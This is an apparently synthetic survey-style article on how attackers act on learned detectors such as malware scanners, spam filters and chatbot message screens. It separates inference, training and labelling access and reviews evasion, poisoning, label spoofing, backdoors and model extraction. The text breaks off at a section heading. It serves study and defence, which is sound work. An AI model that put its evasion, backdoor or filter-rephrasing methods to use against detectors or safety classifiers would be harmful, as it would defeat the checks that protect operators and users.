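# Where an Attacker Can Act on a Learned Detector: Inference, Training and Labelling

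## How a learned detector is built, labelled and used

A learned detector is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless using a rule it derived from labelled examples. Antivirus companies use them to flag malicious software (malware), mail providers to catch spam, network operators to spot intrusions, and AI companies to screen the messages people send to chatbots. Learned detectors work alongside an older tool called the signature. A signature is a hash or a characteristic run of bytes that an analyst takes from a known malicious file so that a scanner can look for it in other files. Unlike a signature, which matches only what somebody has already caught, a learned detector can flag a file that nobody has examined, provided the file resembles malicious ones in its training data.

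Learning from examples also lets attackers interfere with the detector. They may send inputs to the finished detector, supply training examples, or influence the labels on those examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, traces attacks on the classifiers in spam filters back to 2004 and the first poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, to 2006.

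### One detector from start to finish

Security companies rarely publish their training data, so the running example here is a public malware detector. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides features and labels for 3.2 million files, detectors trained on them, and code for repeating the process.

Each day from September 2023 to December 2024, they collected files new to VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and have many antivirus engines scan it. From each week's files they drew 50,500, half malicious and half benign, skipping near-duplicates. We call one such file x.

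Every x needs a label y, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The labeller L is the person or process that assigns it, so y = L(x). Joyce and colleagues used a counting rule as L. They looked each file up again at least 90 days after its first submission, to give the antivirus companies time to update their products, and counted the engines that flagged it. A file got y = 0 if no engine flagged it, and y = 1 if five or more engines with no known business or data-sharing ties did. They discarded the unclear files, which makes the labels cleaner but also makes the data easier to classify than what a deployed detector receives.

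A learning algorithm cannot use a raw file directly, so a feature extractor φ turns it into a list of numbers, φ(x). EMBER2024 uses 2,568 numbers, which include file size, how often each byte value occurs, counts of telling strings such as web addresses, header fields, and details of the file's code-signing certificate. This step discards most of the file's content. An antivirus engine may react to a few bytes that leave φ(x) almost unchanged, so the labeller and the detector can base their decisions on quite different information about the same file.

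The labelled files form the training set S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}. A training procedure A takes S and produces the detector, f = A(S). Here A was LightGBM, a standard program that builds decision trees one after another. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. An error is a disagreement with the label y, so a wrong label pushes f towards reproducing the mistake.

Joyce and colleagues trained the detector on files from the first 52 weeks (2,626,000 files) and tested it on files from the following 12 (606,000 files). A random split would have let the detector train on later relatives of its test files. The detector gives each file a score, and the operator chooses a cut-off above which a file counts as malicious. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of benign test files, the detector caught 94.48% of the malicious ones.

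That number measures agreement with L. The test labels came from the same counting rule as the training labels, so malware that every engine had missed for three months would be labelled benign in either set, and detecting it in the test set would be scored as an error.

A deployed detector receives new files without a label y, and it becomes outdated as malware changes. Joyce and colleagues saw little overall decline over the 12 test weeks, but their results were worse on novel malware. They measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is at most 1 and is higher when a detector catches more malware with fewer false alarms. The score was about 0.997 on the ordinary test set, 0.90 when the malware came from 75 families absent from the training data, and 0.57 when it consisted of 6,315 files that no engine on VirusTotal had detected at first. This score falls when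 malware is rare in the test data, but rarity does not explain the 0.57, because the new-family test had even fewer malicious files and the same benign ones. The usual remedy for an outdated detector is to retrain it by collecting recent files, labelling them and running A again, so S is never finished and outsiders keep contributing to it.

Other detectors follow the same scheme with different features and labels. A spam filter gets many of its labels from users who report messages as junk. These labels arrive quickly and are free, but the mail provider has never vetted the people who supply them. A classifier that screens chatbot messages usually has no hand-built φ, because a neural network computes its own features from the text. Its labels come from paid annotators or from another language model that applies a written policy.

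### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless input that the detector flags. A false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. Moving the cut-off to reduce one increases the other, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. According to Joyce and colleagues, many malware detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Detectors need such strict limits on false positives because malware is rare on ordinary machines. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) uses a month of records from a large security vendor, covering tens of millions of Windows devices. The vendor's antivirus program looked up 686.5 million files and raised alerts on 1.9 million. If all those alerts were correct and every other file was harmless, a detector with EMBER2024's figures would catch about 1.8 million of the malicious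 files and raise 6.8 million false alarms. Nearly four in five alerts would be wrong, and each might quarantine a program that somebody needs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, false alarms would drop to about 685,000, but the detector would miss some more malware.

At such low false-positive rates, a detector's cut-off depends on a small number of labels. EMBER2024's test set has 303,000 files labelled benign, so a limit of 0.1% allows 303 false positives, and the 303 highest-scoring of these files determine the cut-off. If a few hundred of those 303 are malware that the labeller missed, the operator will set the cut-off too high and let other malware through, even if nothing went wrong in training.

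### Where the labels come from

Files are easier to get than reliable labels. VirusTotal received over a million new files a day when van Liebergen and colleagues measured it in late 2021, and Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the company's systems found an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025. Labelling EMBER2024's training set by hand would take one analyst over two hundred working years, even at ten minutes a file.

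The scale of hand labelling is clearest in studies that check other people's labels, because they need it. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) analysed 200 Android apps by hand for *Maat*. Zhu, Shi and colleagues assembled 356 files of known class for *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They made the 120 malicious files by disguising four existing ransomware programs, so they could be sure the files were malicious.

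Larger datasets usually take their "ground truth" from another system's verdicts. Benign examples tend to come from sources that vet their content, such as the Google Play store. For malicious examples, *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers and companies use the outputs of VirusTotal's antivirus engines as training labels. Any error in those outputs, including one that an attacker has provoked, passes into the new detector.

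VirusTotal itself does not label anything. In VirusTotal's *How it works* the company calls itself an aggregator: it runs a file past more than 70 scanners and blocklisting services and returns what each reported. VirusTotal's *Contributors* disclaims responsibility for the false positives of the tools it uses. The user has to turn some 70 answers into one, and nearly everyone does so by counting. If d(x) is the number of engines that flag x, the rule is L(x) = 1 when d(x) ≥ t, for some threshold t. (This t belongs to the labeller. It has nothing to do with the detector's own cut-off.)

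There is no standard value for t. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal and found that 50 used t = 1, so one engine's alarm was enough. Nine set it between 2 and 4, fifteen set it at 5 or more, and eight used a percentage of the engines. Ten relied on a hand-picked group of reputable engines, though the groups differed between papers. In 104 of the 115, the researchers took only one snapshot of the verdicts. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) found that most papers still use a threshold, but rarely one as large as 40.

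Many files' labels depend on t, the number of engines that must flag a file before it is labelled malicious. IMDEA Software's (2023) account of a study by van Liebergen and colleagues puts the malicious share of VirusTotal's intake at 47% when t is one and 41% when t is four. At a million new files a day, that difference of six percentage points is roughly 60,000 files a day.

If t, the number of engines that must flag an app for it to be labelled malicious, is low, one engine's mistake can become a label. If t is high, new malware is labelled benign because detections accumulate slowly. Salem and colleagues came across the second problem by accident. Their detector had classified an app as benign because it closely matched a reference app in a published data set. The reference app had been labelled benign because a 2013 scan produced no detections. When Salem and colleagues had it scanned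 again in 2018, 17 engines flagged it, and six months later the count was down to 10. The app is now malicious under a rule of t = 1, but still benign under the rule of another well-known data set, which requires detections from half the engines.

The best threshold t, the number of engines that must flag an app for it to be labelled malicious, depended on the age of the apps. For a large collection of older apps, the most accurate thresholds lay between 10 and 13. Those values failed on apps from 2019, where 3 or 4 did better because few engines had yet recognised the newer malware. VirusTotal also adds and drops engines, which researchers cannot control. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) reports that within six weeks, VirusTotal's reports on two malicious apps no longer included engines that had correctly flagged them, and that this changed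 the accuracy of every threshold studied. The test set held only ten malicious apps, so these two weigh heavily in the result.

*Maat* also tests how much the labeller affects the finished detector. Salem and colleagues used 6,172 apps and Drebin, a well-known Android detector, and changed only L, keeping φ and A fixed. They scored each resulting detector on 100 hand-labelled apps, using a correlation measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Across five scan dates in July and August 2019, labels from t = 4 gave scores between 0.22 and 0.43, and labels from t = 1 gave scores between 0.15 and 0.31. With t = 10 the score was 0.00 every time. The test set was small, with only 24 malicious apps, so the exact values deserve little weight. Still, with the same apps and algorithm, the detector was either weak or useless depending on t, which researchers mostly choose by intuition.

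Maat proposes a labelling method of the same name. Instead of counting how many engines flag an app, it uses a second learned model that takes each engine's verdict as input. Detectors trained on its labels did better on average than those trained on count-based labels, but not in every case. Maat also needs labelled apps to learn from. Its malicious examples came from a data set built by selecting apps that half the engines flagged and then checking samples from each family by hand, so the method still depends on a threshold and a small amount of human work.

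Zhu and colleagues are more favourable to counting. They had more than 14,000 files scanned daily for over a year and found that individual engines changed their verdicts frequently, with more than half of the changes reversed the next day. Aggregating the verdicts smooths this out, and any threshold t from 2 to 39 gave fairly stable labels, though stable labels can still be wrong. On their files of known class, a threshold below about 15 balanced the two kinds of error reasonably well, but no threshold worked well once they included harmless programs whose code had been through the same disguising tools as the ransomware.

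They also found that the engines are not independent. Some groups give nearly identical results over time, and some engines' results tend to follow those of others, so five detections may amount to a single result repeated. Joyce and colleagues' requirement that engines be unrelated guards against this only where the relationship is known. VirusTotal shares scan results with the participating companies, which use them to improve their products, and this is one plausible way for a mistake to spread between engines.

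### What an attacker wants

Attackers who interfere with a detector may have different goals. One is evasion, in which the attacker wants a harmful input to pass as harmless, so that a malware author's program runs or a spammer's message reaches the inbox. "Evasion" often refers only to disguising an input after training, but as the name of a goal it covers any way of achieving that result, including corrupting the training data.

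In a defamation attack, the attacker gets someone else's harmless input flagged as harmful. Lan and colleagues, who study this in Android apps, say that a false alarm damages a developer's reputation and market share, and suggest that a state could use the same attack to suppress legitimate software. Getting a spam filter to file a rival's newsletters as junk is a milder case.

The third goal is to make the detector less accurate in general, rather than on any particular input. Operators tolerate so few false positives that the attacker only has to push them somewhat above the operator's limit. The operator must then either raise the cut-off and lose detections, or switch the detector off.

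Vassilev and colleagues class this last goal as an attack on availability, and the first two as attacks on integrity, in which the system produces the outputs the attacker chose. They add a third class, privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data. An ordinary test reveals a general loss of accuracy, provided the test labels are sound, but an operator could easily miss one defamed app among 303,000 benign test files, which changes the false-positive rate by only about 0.0003 percentage points.

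## Three positions an attacker can hold, and how to tell them apart

An attacker's options depend on which part of f = A(S) they can reach: the finished detector f, the inputs in S or the labels in S. These positions are easy to confuse because a single upload or click can involve two of them.

### Definitions

Let c(x) be the true class of an input x, which is 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, regardless of its recorded label. A label y is correct when y = c(x).

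With inference access, the attacker chooses an input x, sends it to f and may see the answer f(x). Neither S nor f changes. An evasion attempt succeeds when c(x) = 1 but f(x) = 0.

With training influence, the attacker adds inputs to S or alters inputs already there, while an honest labeller assigns the labels. The operator then trains on a different set S′ and gets a different detector, f′ = A(S′). Each example the attacker contributed has the form (x, c(x)). The attacker still holds this position if the labeller makes a mistake that the attacker neither caused nor relied on.

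An attacker with labelling influence changes some labels but leaves the inputs x₁, …, xₙ the same, so S′ = {(x₁, y₁′), …, (xₙ, yₙ′)} and again f′ = A(S′). The attacker may enter the new labels personally or mislead the labeller L into assigning them.

A toy detector illustrates the difference. Suppose φ turns each file into one number, and A puts the cut-off halfway between the average scores of the harmless and harmful training files. The harmless files score 1, 2 and 3 and the harmful ones 7, 8 and 9, so the cut-off is 5. The attacker has a malicious program that scores 6.

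An attacker with inference access can rewrite the program until it scores 4. An attacker with training influence can contribute two harmless files that score 8. These files are correctly labelled, but they raise the harmless average to 4.4 and the cut-off to 6.2. An attacker with labelling influence can get the files that score 7 and 8 labelled harmless, which moves the cut-off to 6.6. The program gets through in all three cases, but only the attacker with inference access has to change it.

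### Three tests

Each test undoes part of the attacker's work to find out whether the attack still succeeds.

The frozen-model test runs the attacker's inputs through a fixed detector trained on data the attacker never touched. If the detector misclassifies them as the attacker intended, the attack needs only inference access.

The correct-label test keeps the attacker's training inputs, sets every label to c(x) and runs A again. If the attack still works, training influence was enough to corrupt the detector without wrong labels. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so training on the harmless message with its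 correct "not spam" label makes the filter more likely to accept the sales pitch.

The unchanged-input test runs A again with the labels that the attacker obtained, but with every training input restored to what it would have been without the attacker. Any example that exists only because the attacker added it is removed, along with its label. If the attack still works, influence over labelling is enough to carry it out.

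That last condition matters because researchers use "label flipping" in two ways. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses it only for attacks that change labels and leave every input alone. Vassilev and colleagues also apply it to an attacker who generates new examples with wrong labels. Such an attacker needs training influence as well, and the attack fails the unchanged-input test.

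The frozen-model test is a sensible first test, since an attack that passes it does not depend on S and will usually pass the others too. The tests show what access a particular attack needs, though the attacker may have more. Passing is also a matter of degree. If an attack's success rate falls from 90% to 50% when the labels are correct, the wrong labels accounted for some of its success. The two retraining tests require a record of what the attacker changed, so they are more useful to a researcher who staged an attack than to an operator who suspects one.

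| Position | What it can read | What it can write | When it acts | Whose inputs it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference access | f's answers to the attacker's own inputs, if the operator reveals them | Inputs sent to f | After training | The attacker's own |
| Training influence | The attacker's own contributions and any public part of S | Inputs in S | When the operator next trains | Anyone's |
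| Labelling influence | The inputs awaiting labels, if the attacker is a labeller; otherwise perhaps nothing | Labels in S, and often in the test set | Between collection and training, or when someone relabels old data | Anyone's |

Many attackers who can influence training or labelling also have inference access, because the detector accepts files or messages from the public. But neither kind of influence guarantees that access. An annotator, for example, may never find out how the finished detector classifies anything.

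Some attackers hold positions outside the table, with so much control over training that they have little need to poison S. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, use "logic corruption" to mean tampering with the learning algorithm, which is A here. Cinà and colleagues describe a related case, in which a company gives its data to an outside firm for training and the firm returns a sabotaged model.

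### Position, knowledge and goal

Attackers in the same position may differ widely in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and Vassilev and colleagues call any attacker in between gray-box.

Attackers in the same position can differ in what they know, as an experiment on network traffic shows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011, not the NIST taxonomy of the same name) describes a detector that learns the normal traffic patterns of a backbone network and raises an alarm on unusual ones. The attackers could all add junk traffic to the training data to hide a later flood meant to knock a service offline. One knew nothing about existing traffic, another knew the current volume on a single link, and the third knew the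 current and future volumes on every link. When the junk increased traffic by 10% on average, the attacker who knew one link raised the share of floods that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

The term "black-box" tends to mix up an attacker's position with the attacker's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues' black-box attacker may be able to query the model, which is a position, but knows nothing else about it. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that the black-box attacker in one earlier paper knew all the model's features, while the one in another had only the raw inputs. They add that this difference matters for malware detectors because security companies often keep their features secret rather than their algorithms.

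An attacker with inference access can gain knowledge of f by probing it with chosen inputs and studying the answers. An attacker can also have knowledge without access. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists the two separately, and one of its examples is an operator who uses a public model. The attacker then knows the model exactly without having accessed the operator's copy.

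An attacker's goal is separate from their position, although some positions suit some goals better. All three positions can be used for evasion, as the toy detector shows. Defamation is harder with inference access alone, because the attacker does not control the target. In the toy example, the attacker cannot edit a rival's harmless program that scores 4, but can add two correctly labelled malicious files that score 2 to the training data. This lowers the cut-off to 3.8, and the detector flags the rival's program. Suciu and colleagues also cite this lack of control to explain why disguising inputs does not help someone who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's app.

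Barreno and colleagues imagine an attacker who sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer. A system that blocks the source of every intrusion would then cut that computer off. The detector classifies the traffic correctly, and the damage comes from the blocking policy. They found few attacks of this sort on learning systems, and suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service without influencing training has easier options.

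### Hard cases

**A user marks spam as "not spam".** If the message would have arrived anyway, the click changes y but not x. This is labelling influence, even if the user is a spammer with an account on the service. A spammer who crafts messages for that account to receive and approve is also using training influence.

Whether this threat is realistic depends on the service. Huang and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter meant for individuals and small organisations, and thought its users were unlikely to corrupt their own filter on purpose. A spammer would have to trick them, and it is easier to trick people into reporting a strange but legitimate-looking message as spam than into approving real spam. They therefore ruled out attacks that needed spam to be labelled "not spam". In a footnote they acknowledge that many webmail users may be malicious and may mislabel messages deliberately.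 They class this as an insider threat and leave it for future work, although anyone who can open an account can become such an insider.

The correct-label test is only as precise as the definition of c(x). In their own attack, Huang and colleagues sent messages stuffed with ordinary words, which users would probably report as spam. They describe such a report as mislabelling because the messages need not advertise anything. But an unwanted message from an attacker is spam by most people's definition, in which case the label is correct and the attack needs only training influence.

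**When an operator logs queries and retrains on them**, a single query can give the attacker two positions at different times. Sending the query requires inference access, and the attacker gains training influence when the operator copies it into S. The frozen-model test separates the two effects, because anything that depends on retraining disappears when f stays fixed. Papernot and colleagues warn that attackers can slowly alter a continuously learning model if they submit crafted inputs while it runs, and say that such attacks are common in spam and intrusion detection.

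The attacker's position also depends on where the labels come from. If an analyst labels the logged queries correctly, the attacker has only training influence. If the operator saves money by using f's own answers as labels, every malicious file that gets past f enters S labelled as harmless, so evasion also gives the attacker labelling influence.

The network detector is a borderline example. Its training data had no labels, but in one experiment, before each weekly retraining, Huang and colleagues removed the traffic that the current detector flagged, which in effect labelled the rest "normal". An attacker who added a little more junk traffic each week could gradually train the detector to accept it. It is unclear whether the true class of junk traffic sent for this purpose is "normal", so the correct-label test is inconclusive.

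**An annotator cannot choose the inputs.** The annotator reads x and writes y, so they have only labelling influence. With two classes, each example has only one wrong label, so a dishonest annotator decides only which examples to mislabel. Even so, 100 examples can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that random label changes can be far less damaging than the worst ones, and that finding the most damaging set is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. If nothing in the batch resembles the file the attacker cares about, changing labels may have little effect on how the detector classifies that file.

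**Someone uploads a file so that a scanner mislabels it.** This is label spoofing, which Lan and colleagues study in Android apps. The attacker alters an app to fool antivirus engines, but the alteration hardly changes φ(x). If the label is set to its true value, the altered app is an ordinary harmless example, so the attack fails the correct-label test. If the original app is restored and the wrong label is kept, A receives almost the same numbers as before and the attack still works, so it passes the unchanged-input test. The harm therefore comes from labelling influence, which the attacker gains by altering the file, rather than from training influence.

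When Lan and colleagues attack one chosen app, they also change features that the detector uses, so that the mislabelled files surround the target. This attack combines labelling influence with training influence.

In a **dirty-label backdoor**, the attacker puts a trigger into some training inputs, gets those examples labelled as the class the attacker wants, and later sends the finished detector a harmful file containing the trigger. This attack fails all three tests. A frozen clean detector has never learned to react to the trigger. If the labels are correct, training gives the detector no basis for associating the trigger with the wrong class. If the trigger is removed from the training inputs, some wrong labels remain but nothing connects them to the trigger. The attack therefore needs training influence, labelling influence and inference access together.

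Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test inputs. A clean-label backdoor doesn't require control of labels, but they report that it typically takes more poisoned examples than one that does. In principle, an attacker could also plant a backdoor by changing only labels, if the chosen pattern already occurred in enough training examples. The word "backdoor" therefore describes an effect, and the attacker's position has to be worked out for each attack.

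### Where earlier taxonomies put labels

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three axes. The first is whether the attack influences training ("causative") or not ("exploratory"). The second is whether it causes false negatives ("integrity") or denies service, usually through false positives ("availability"). The third is whether it targets particular inputs or a broad range of them. Together the axes give eight classes, and none is specific to labelling.

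Barreno and colleagues do address labels in their assumptions. They suppose that the learner has some way of getting true labels, and say it is sometimes safe to assume that the attacker cannot choose them, for example when people have carefully labelled the data by hand. In their formal model, however, the causative attacker picks a distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, so the model allows the attacker to control both. Huang and colleagues keep the same axes, add privacy attacks, and discuss faulty labels under the practical limits that each application places on an attacker.

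The broad division is still in use. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) separates causative from exploratory attacks and lists label flipping as one type of poisoning. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the equivalent distinction between evasion at test time and poisoning at training time.

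Papernot and colleagues classify attacks by phase, training or inference, and come closer to isolating labels. Within training, they distinguish "label manipulation", in which the attacker can modify only labels, from "input manipulation", in which the attacker can corrupt labels as well as inputs. This makes the label attacker a weaker version of the input attacker, and leaves no category for someone who controls inputs while others label them honestly, such as a malware author who uploads files to a well-run scanning service.

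That malware author is the attacker Suciu and colleagues had in mind. They describe attackers along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- features: which features the attacker knows
- algorithm: what the attacker knows about the learning method
- instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has
- leverage: which features the attacker can modify

Three of the four dimensions in Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model concern the attacker's knowledge, and the fourth, leverage, concerns only what the attacker can change in an input. The model leaves out control of labels because an "oracle", such as VirusTotal or a human annotator, assigns them. Suciu and colleagues criticise earlier targeted attacks for requiring control of the labelling process, and their own poisoning experiments require clean labels.

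Bitton and colleagues name data labelling as a component that needs protection, and they list "training data access" and "labeled data access" as separate capabilities. They describe poisoning attacks as requiring access to training data, raw data and predictions. Access to labels comes up only in attacks on privacy, where the attacker wants to read them.

Eight experts also rated how difficult each kind of access is to get. They considered both training data and labels hard to reach, and poisoning received a fairly low severity score because it requires writing to the training set. That is reasonable for a company whose data sits on an internal server, but much less convincing for a spam filter trained on clicks from the public or a malware detector trained on files that strangers upload.

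NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists six attacker capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, control of source code, query access and "label limit". The last is odd because it is a restriction. An attacker under a label limit cannot control the labels of poisoned examples, as in clean-label poisoning. Label control is the default, since the attacker is assumed to have it in "regular" poisoning.

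Elsewhere in the document, Vassilev and colleagues list labels separately from training data among the things an attacker might control, and they include "label control" among the capabilities that poisoning uses. Other works use the restrictive reading. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which draws on an earlier NIST edition, explains a label limit as having no control over labels. *SoK: The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research* (2024) omits the entry and mentions the restriction under control of training data.

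Cinà and colleagues, whose framework inspired NIST's classification of poisoning, treat changes to labels and inputs most evenly. They say a poisoning attack may alter either or both. But they present these changes as ways of manipulating data and say less about who can carry them out.

### Should labelling count as a separate position?

Labelling influence can reasonably be treated as a kind of training influence. The training procedure A receives only pairs (x, y), and changing a label from y to y′ has the same effect on the training set S as deleting (x, y) and inserting (x, y′). A theory of how A responds to corrupted pairs therefore covers both kinds of influence.

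Some defences also work the same way whether the attacker holds the training or the labelling position. Barreno and colleagues propose one called Reject On Negative Impact, which trains a detector with and without a new example and discards the example if it causes substantially more errors on a set with known labels, whether the input or the label is at fault. A detector that learns without labels, such as the one for network traffic, may have no labelling position for an attacker to hold.

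But the two positions allow different training sets. Someone with training influence can add any pair (x, c(x)), so they cannot add a known piece of malware labelled "harmless". Someone with labelling influence can create that pair, but cannot add a file that nobody collected. Neither position is therefore a weaker form of the other, so Papernot and colleagues' ladder does not fit.

Different people also tend to hold the two positions. A dishonest annotator can still mislabel files from vetted sources, and a file designed to mislead A can get past checks on annotators because its label is correct.

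An attacker who can influence labelling can also affect the test set, since operators often use the same labeller for training and test data. If the attacker corrupts the test labels in the same way as the training labels, the poisoned detector's outputs will match them and it will look accurate, even when the attack has damaged its general performance.

How much an attacker gains from controlling labels also depends on the goal, a difference that is lost if all of these attacks are called "poisoning". When Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, they assumed that all their messages would enter training as spam. They note that also getting messages labelled "not spam" would make integrity attacks easier but would help little with availability attacks.

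Label spoofing is the hardest case for treating labelling as a separate position. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate clean-label poisoning with attackers who submit files to a malware platform where antivirus software assigns the labels, so the attackers control the examples but not the labels. Lan and colleagues' attackers use the same kind of upload to get the labels they want. If anyone who can submit inputs can also influence the labeller, the training and labelling positions no longer seem distinct.

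However, the distinction between training and labelling disappears only when the labeller is easy to fool. With careful hand labelling, the same upload would give the attacker only training influence. Keeping the positions separate is useful in practice because an operator can investigate how easily L is misled and replace it without changing φ or A. Separating them is also the only way to find out whether labels are an especially efficient target, since that requires comparing attacks that change only labels with attacks that change only inputs.

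## What an attacker can do with inference access alone

How far inference access gets an attacker depends largely on what the detector sends back.

### Grades of access

An attacker with the least access submits inputs and never learns the result, like a spammer who mails strangers. With more access, the attacker sees a yes-or-no verdict, which anyone can get by installing an antivirus product. Some services also return the score that the detector compares with its cut-off. An attacker with the most access has a copy of the model, and can test inputs in private and calculate which changes would lower the score fastest.

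In the toy detector from the previous section, the cut-off was 5 and the attacker's program scored 6. A blind attacker has to guess how much to change the program. An attacker who sees verdicts can try a large change, then a smaller one, and close in on 5 by halving the gap each time. If the detector returns scores, the attacker learns from every query how much the last change helped. An attacker with a copy of the detector can read the cut-off directly.

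### Evasion as an optimisation problem

The attacker starts with a harmful input x and looks for an altered version x′ that solves

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = 0 and x′ doing the same harm as x.

The attacker may try to minimise the number of edits, the size of the change or the effort of making it. The modified input x′ must also still do the harm the attacker wants, which is a stricter condition than c(x′) = 1. Ransomware that no longer encrypts anything but still damages the machine is malicious, but useless to its author. In practice, many attackers don't minimise anything and stop at the first x′ that evades the detector.

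An attacker with a copy of a neural network can calculate which changes to an input would lower its score fastest. With scores alone, the attacker can estimate this by trying changes and keeping those that lower the score. Verdicts are less informative, because the answer stays "malicious" until some change flips it. Methods for this case often start from an input that already passes and move it towards the original malicious input while keeping the verdict harmless. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

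A transfer attack needs no queries to f. The attacker trains a substitute detector g, whose internals they can see, finds an input that fools g, and sends that input to f. This works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, which they often do if they have learned from similar data.

### Why a program is harder to alter than an image

An attacker can slightly shift every brightness value in an image without a person noticing, but one wrong byte may stop a program from running. The malware detector also receives only φ(x), a list of numbers, and many nearby lists correspond to no working program. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem. Adding a feature to an Android app is fairly easy because the attacker can insert code that does nothing important, but removing one may mean removing the code that does the harm.

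An attacker may be able to change only a few of the features a detector uses. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, use a Windows data set with 2,381 features and count only 17 that an attacker could alter without breaking the file.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a Windows detector that regularly readjusts to new malware. When they changed the feature values directly, with full knowledge of the model, every attempt succeeded. When they altered programs that had to keep working, guided only by the detector's scores, 13% of attempts succeeded. Some of the gap comes from knowing less about the model in the second attack, so the gap overstates how much having to keep the program working protects the detector.

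An attacker can enlarge a program to several times its size without arousing a user's suspicion, because nobody looks at a program as they would an image. But size alone achieves little. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried an older method whose changes came to about three and a half times the original file's size, and it evaded real antivirus products only 9% of the time.

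*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) criticises most evasion research for assuming that attackers change features directly, by small and continuous amounts. To get a harmful request past a chatbot's text filter, an attacker can rephrase the whole request. Every word may change while the meaning stays the same, so the distance between x and x′ is a poor measure of how hard the attack was.

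### Twenty queries per app

McFadden and colleagues measured what an attacker can achieve when the target returns only verdicts. They used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious, and seven detector designs with three versions of φ. The attacker could insert fragments of code from harmless apps and query the target at most 20 times per app. The attacker also had a substitute detector, trained on different apps from the same collection. A reinforcement-learning program used the substitute to learn, by trial and error, which fragment to insert next and when to query.

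Across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, 78.8% of the malicious apps evaded the target, after an average of 7.4 queries per app. The rate was 96.6% when the substitute had the target's design and features, and 73.0% when it differed in design, features and training year. When the researchers sent the target the apps that had evaded the substitute, without adapting them to the target's verdicts, only 43.3% evaded it. Adapting the apps to a few verdicts therefore nearly doubled the success rate.

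An attacker who chose both the fragments and the query times at random still had a 59.4% success rate. The learned strategy added about 19 percentage points, so most of the success came from having plenty of harmless code to insert and several tries.

These rates depend on the setting and on how the apps were labelled. McFadden and colleagues tracked each fragment's known effect on φ(x) and assumed that the altered app would still run. In their main data set, an app counted as malicious if two VirusTotal engines flagged it. When they raised that threshold to four, the attacker's success rate rose to 94.1%. They attribute this partly to cleaner labels, which gave the attacker a better substitute, and partly to a change in which apps qualified for the test.

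### Copying the detector

An attacker can also use queries to build the substitute g. In model extraction, they send many inputs to f and train g on the pairs (x, f(x)), so f supplies the labels. *HODA* (2021) distinguishes attackers who want a free product, and so need g to be accurate, from those preparing to evade f, who need g to agree with f even where f is wrong.

An attacker can copy a detector with far fewer queries if it returns scores rather than only verdicts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces this finding to work from 2016 on commercial prediction services. The simplest case is a linear detector whose score is w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x) + b. A verdict shows only whether this sum exceeds the cut-off, but each exact score gives an attacker who knows φ one equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries reveal the whole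 model. With EMBER2024's 2,568 features, that would be 2,569 queries.

An attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts can still succeed by making many queries. Yang, Wang and colleagues used verdicts alone to copy the file-scanning component of 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender and Kaspersky. On average, the copies agreed with the originals on 97.43% of test files. The products classified 91.46% of the files correctly, so a perfect malware detector would have agreed with them that often, and accurate detection alone could account for most of the copies' agreement. The additional agreement shows that the copies had reproduced many of the products' errors. Files altered using the copies as a guide evaded the products 84% of the time.

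The attack needed about 67 queries per malicious file, or almost seven million per product for a training set with some 100,000 malicious files. This was feasible because the products ran on the attacker's own computer and most had no strict query limit. A cloud service might have noticed the queries. The attack also targeted only the scanning of files at rest, so a product that watches programs run might still catch the altered malware.

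An attacker can query a labeller in the same way, to learn what sways it.

### What a drift detector adds

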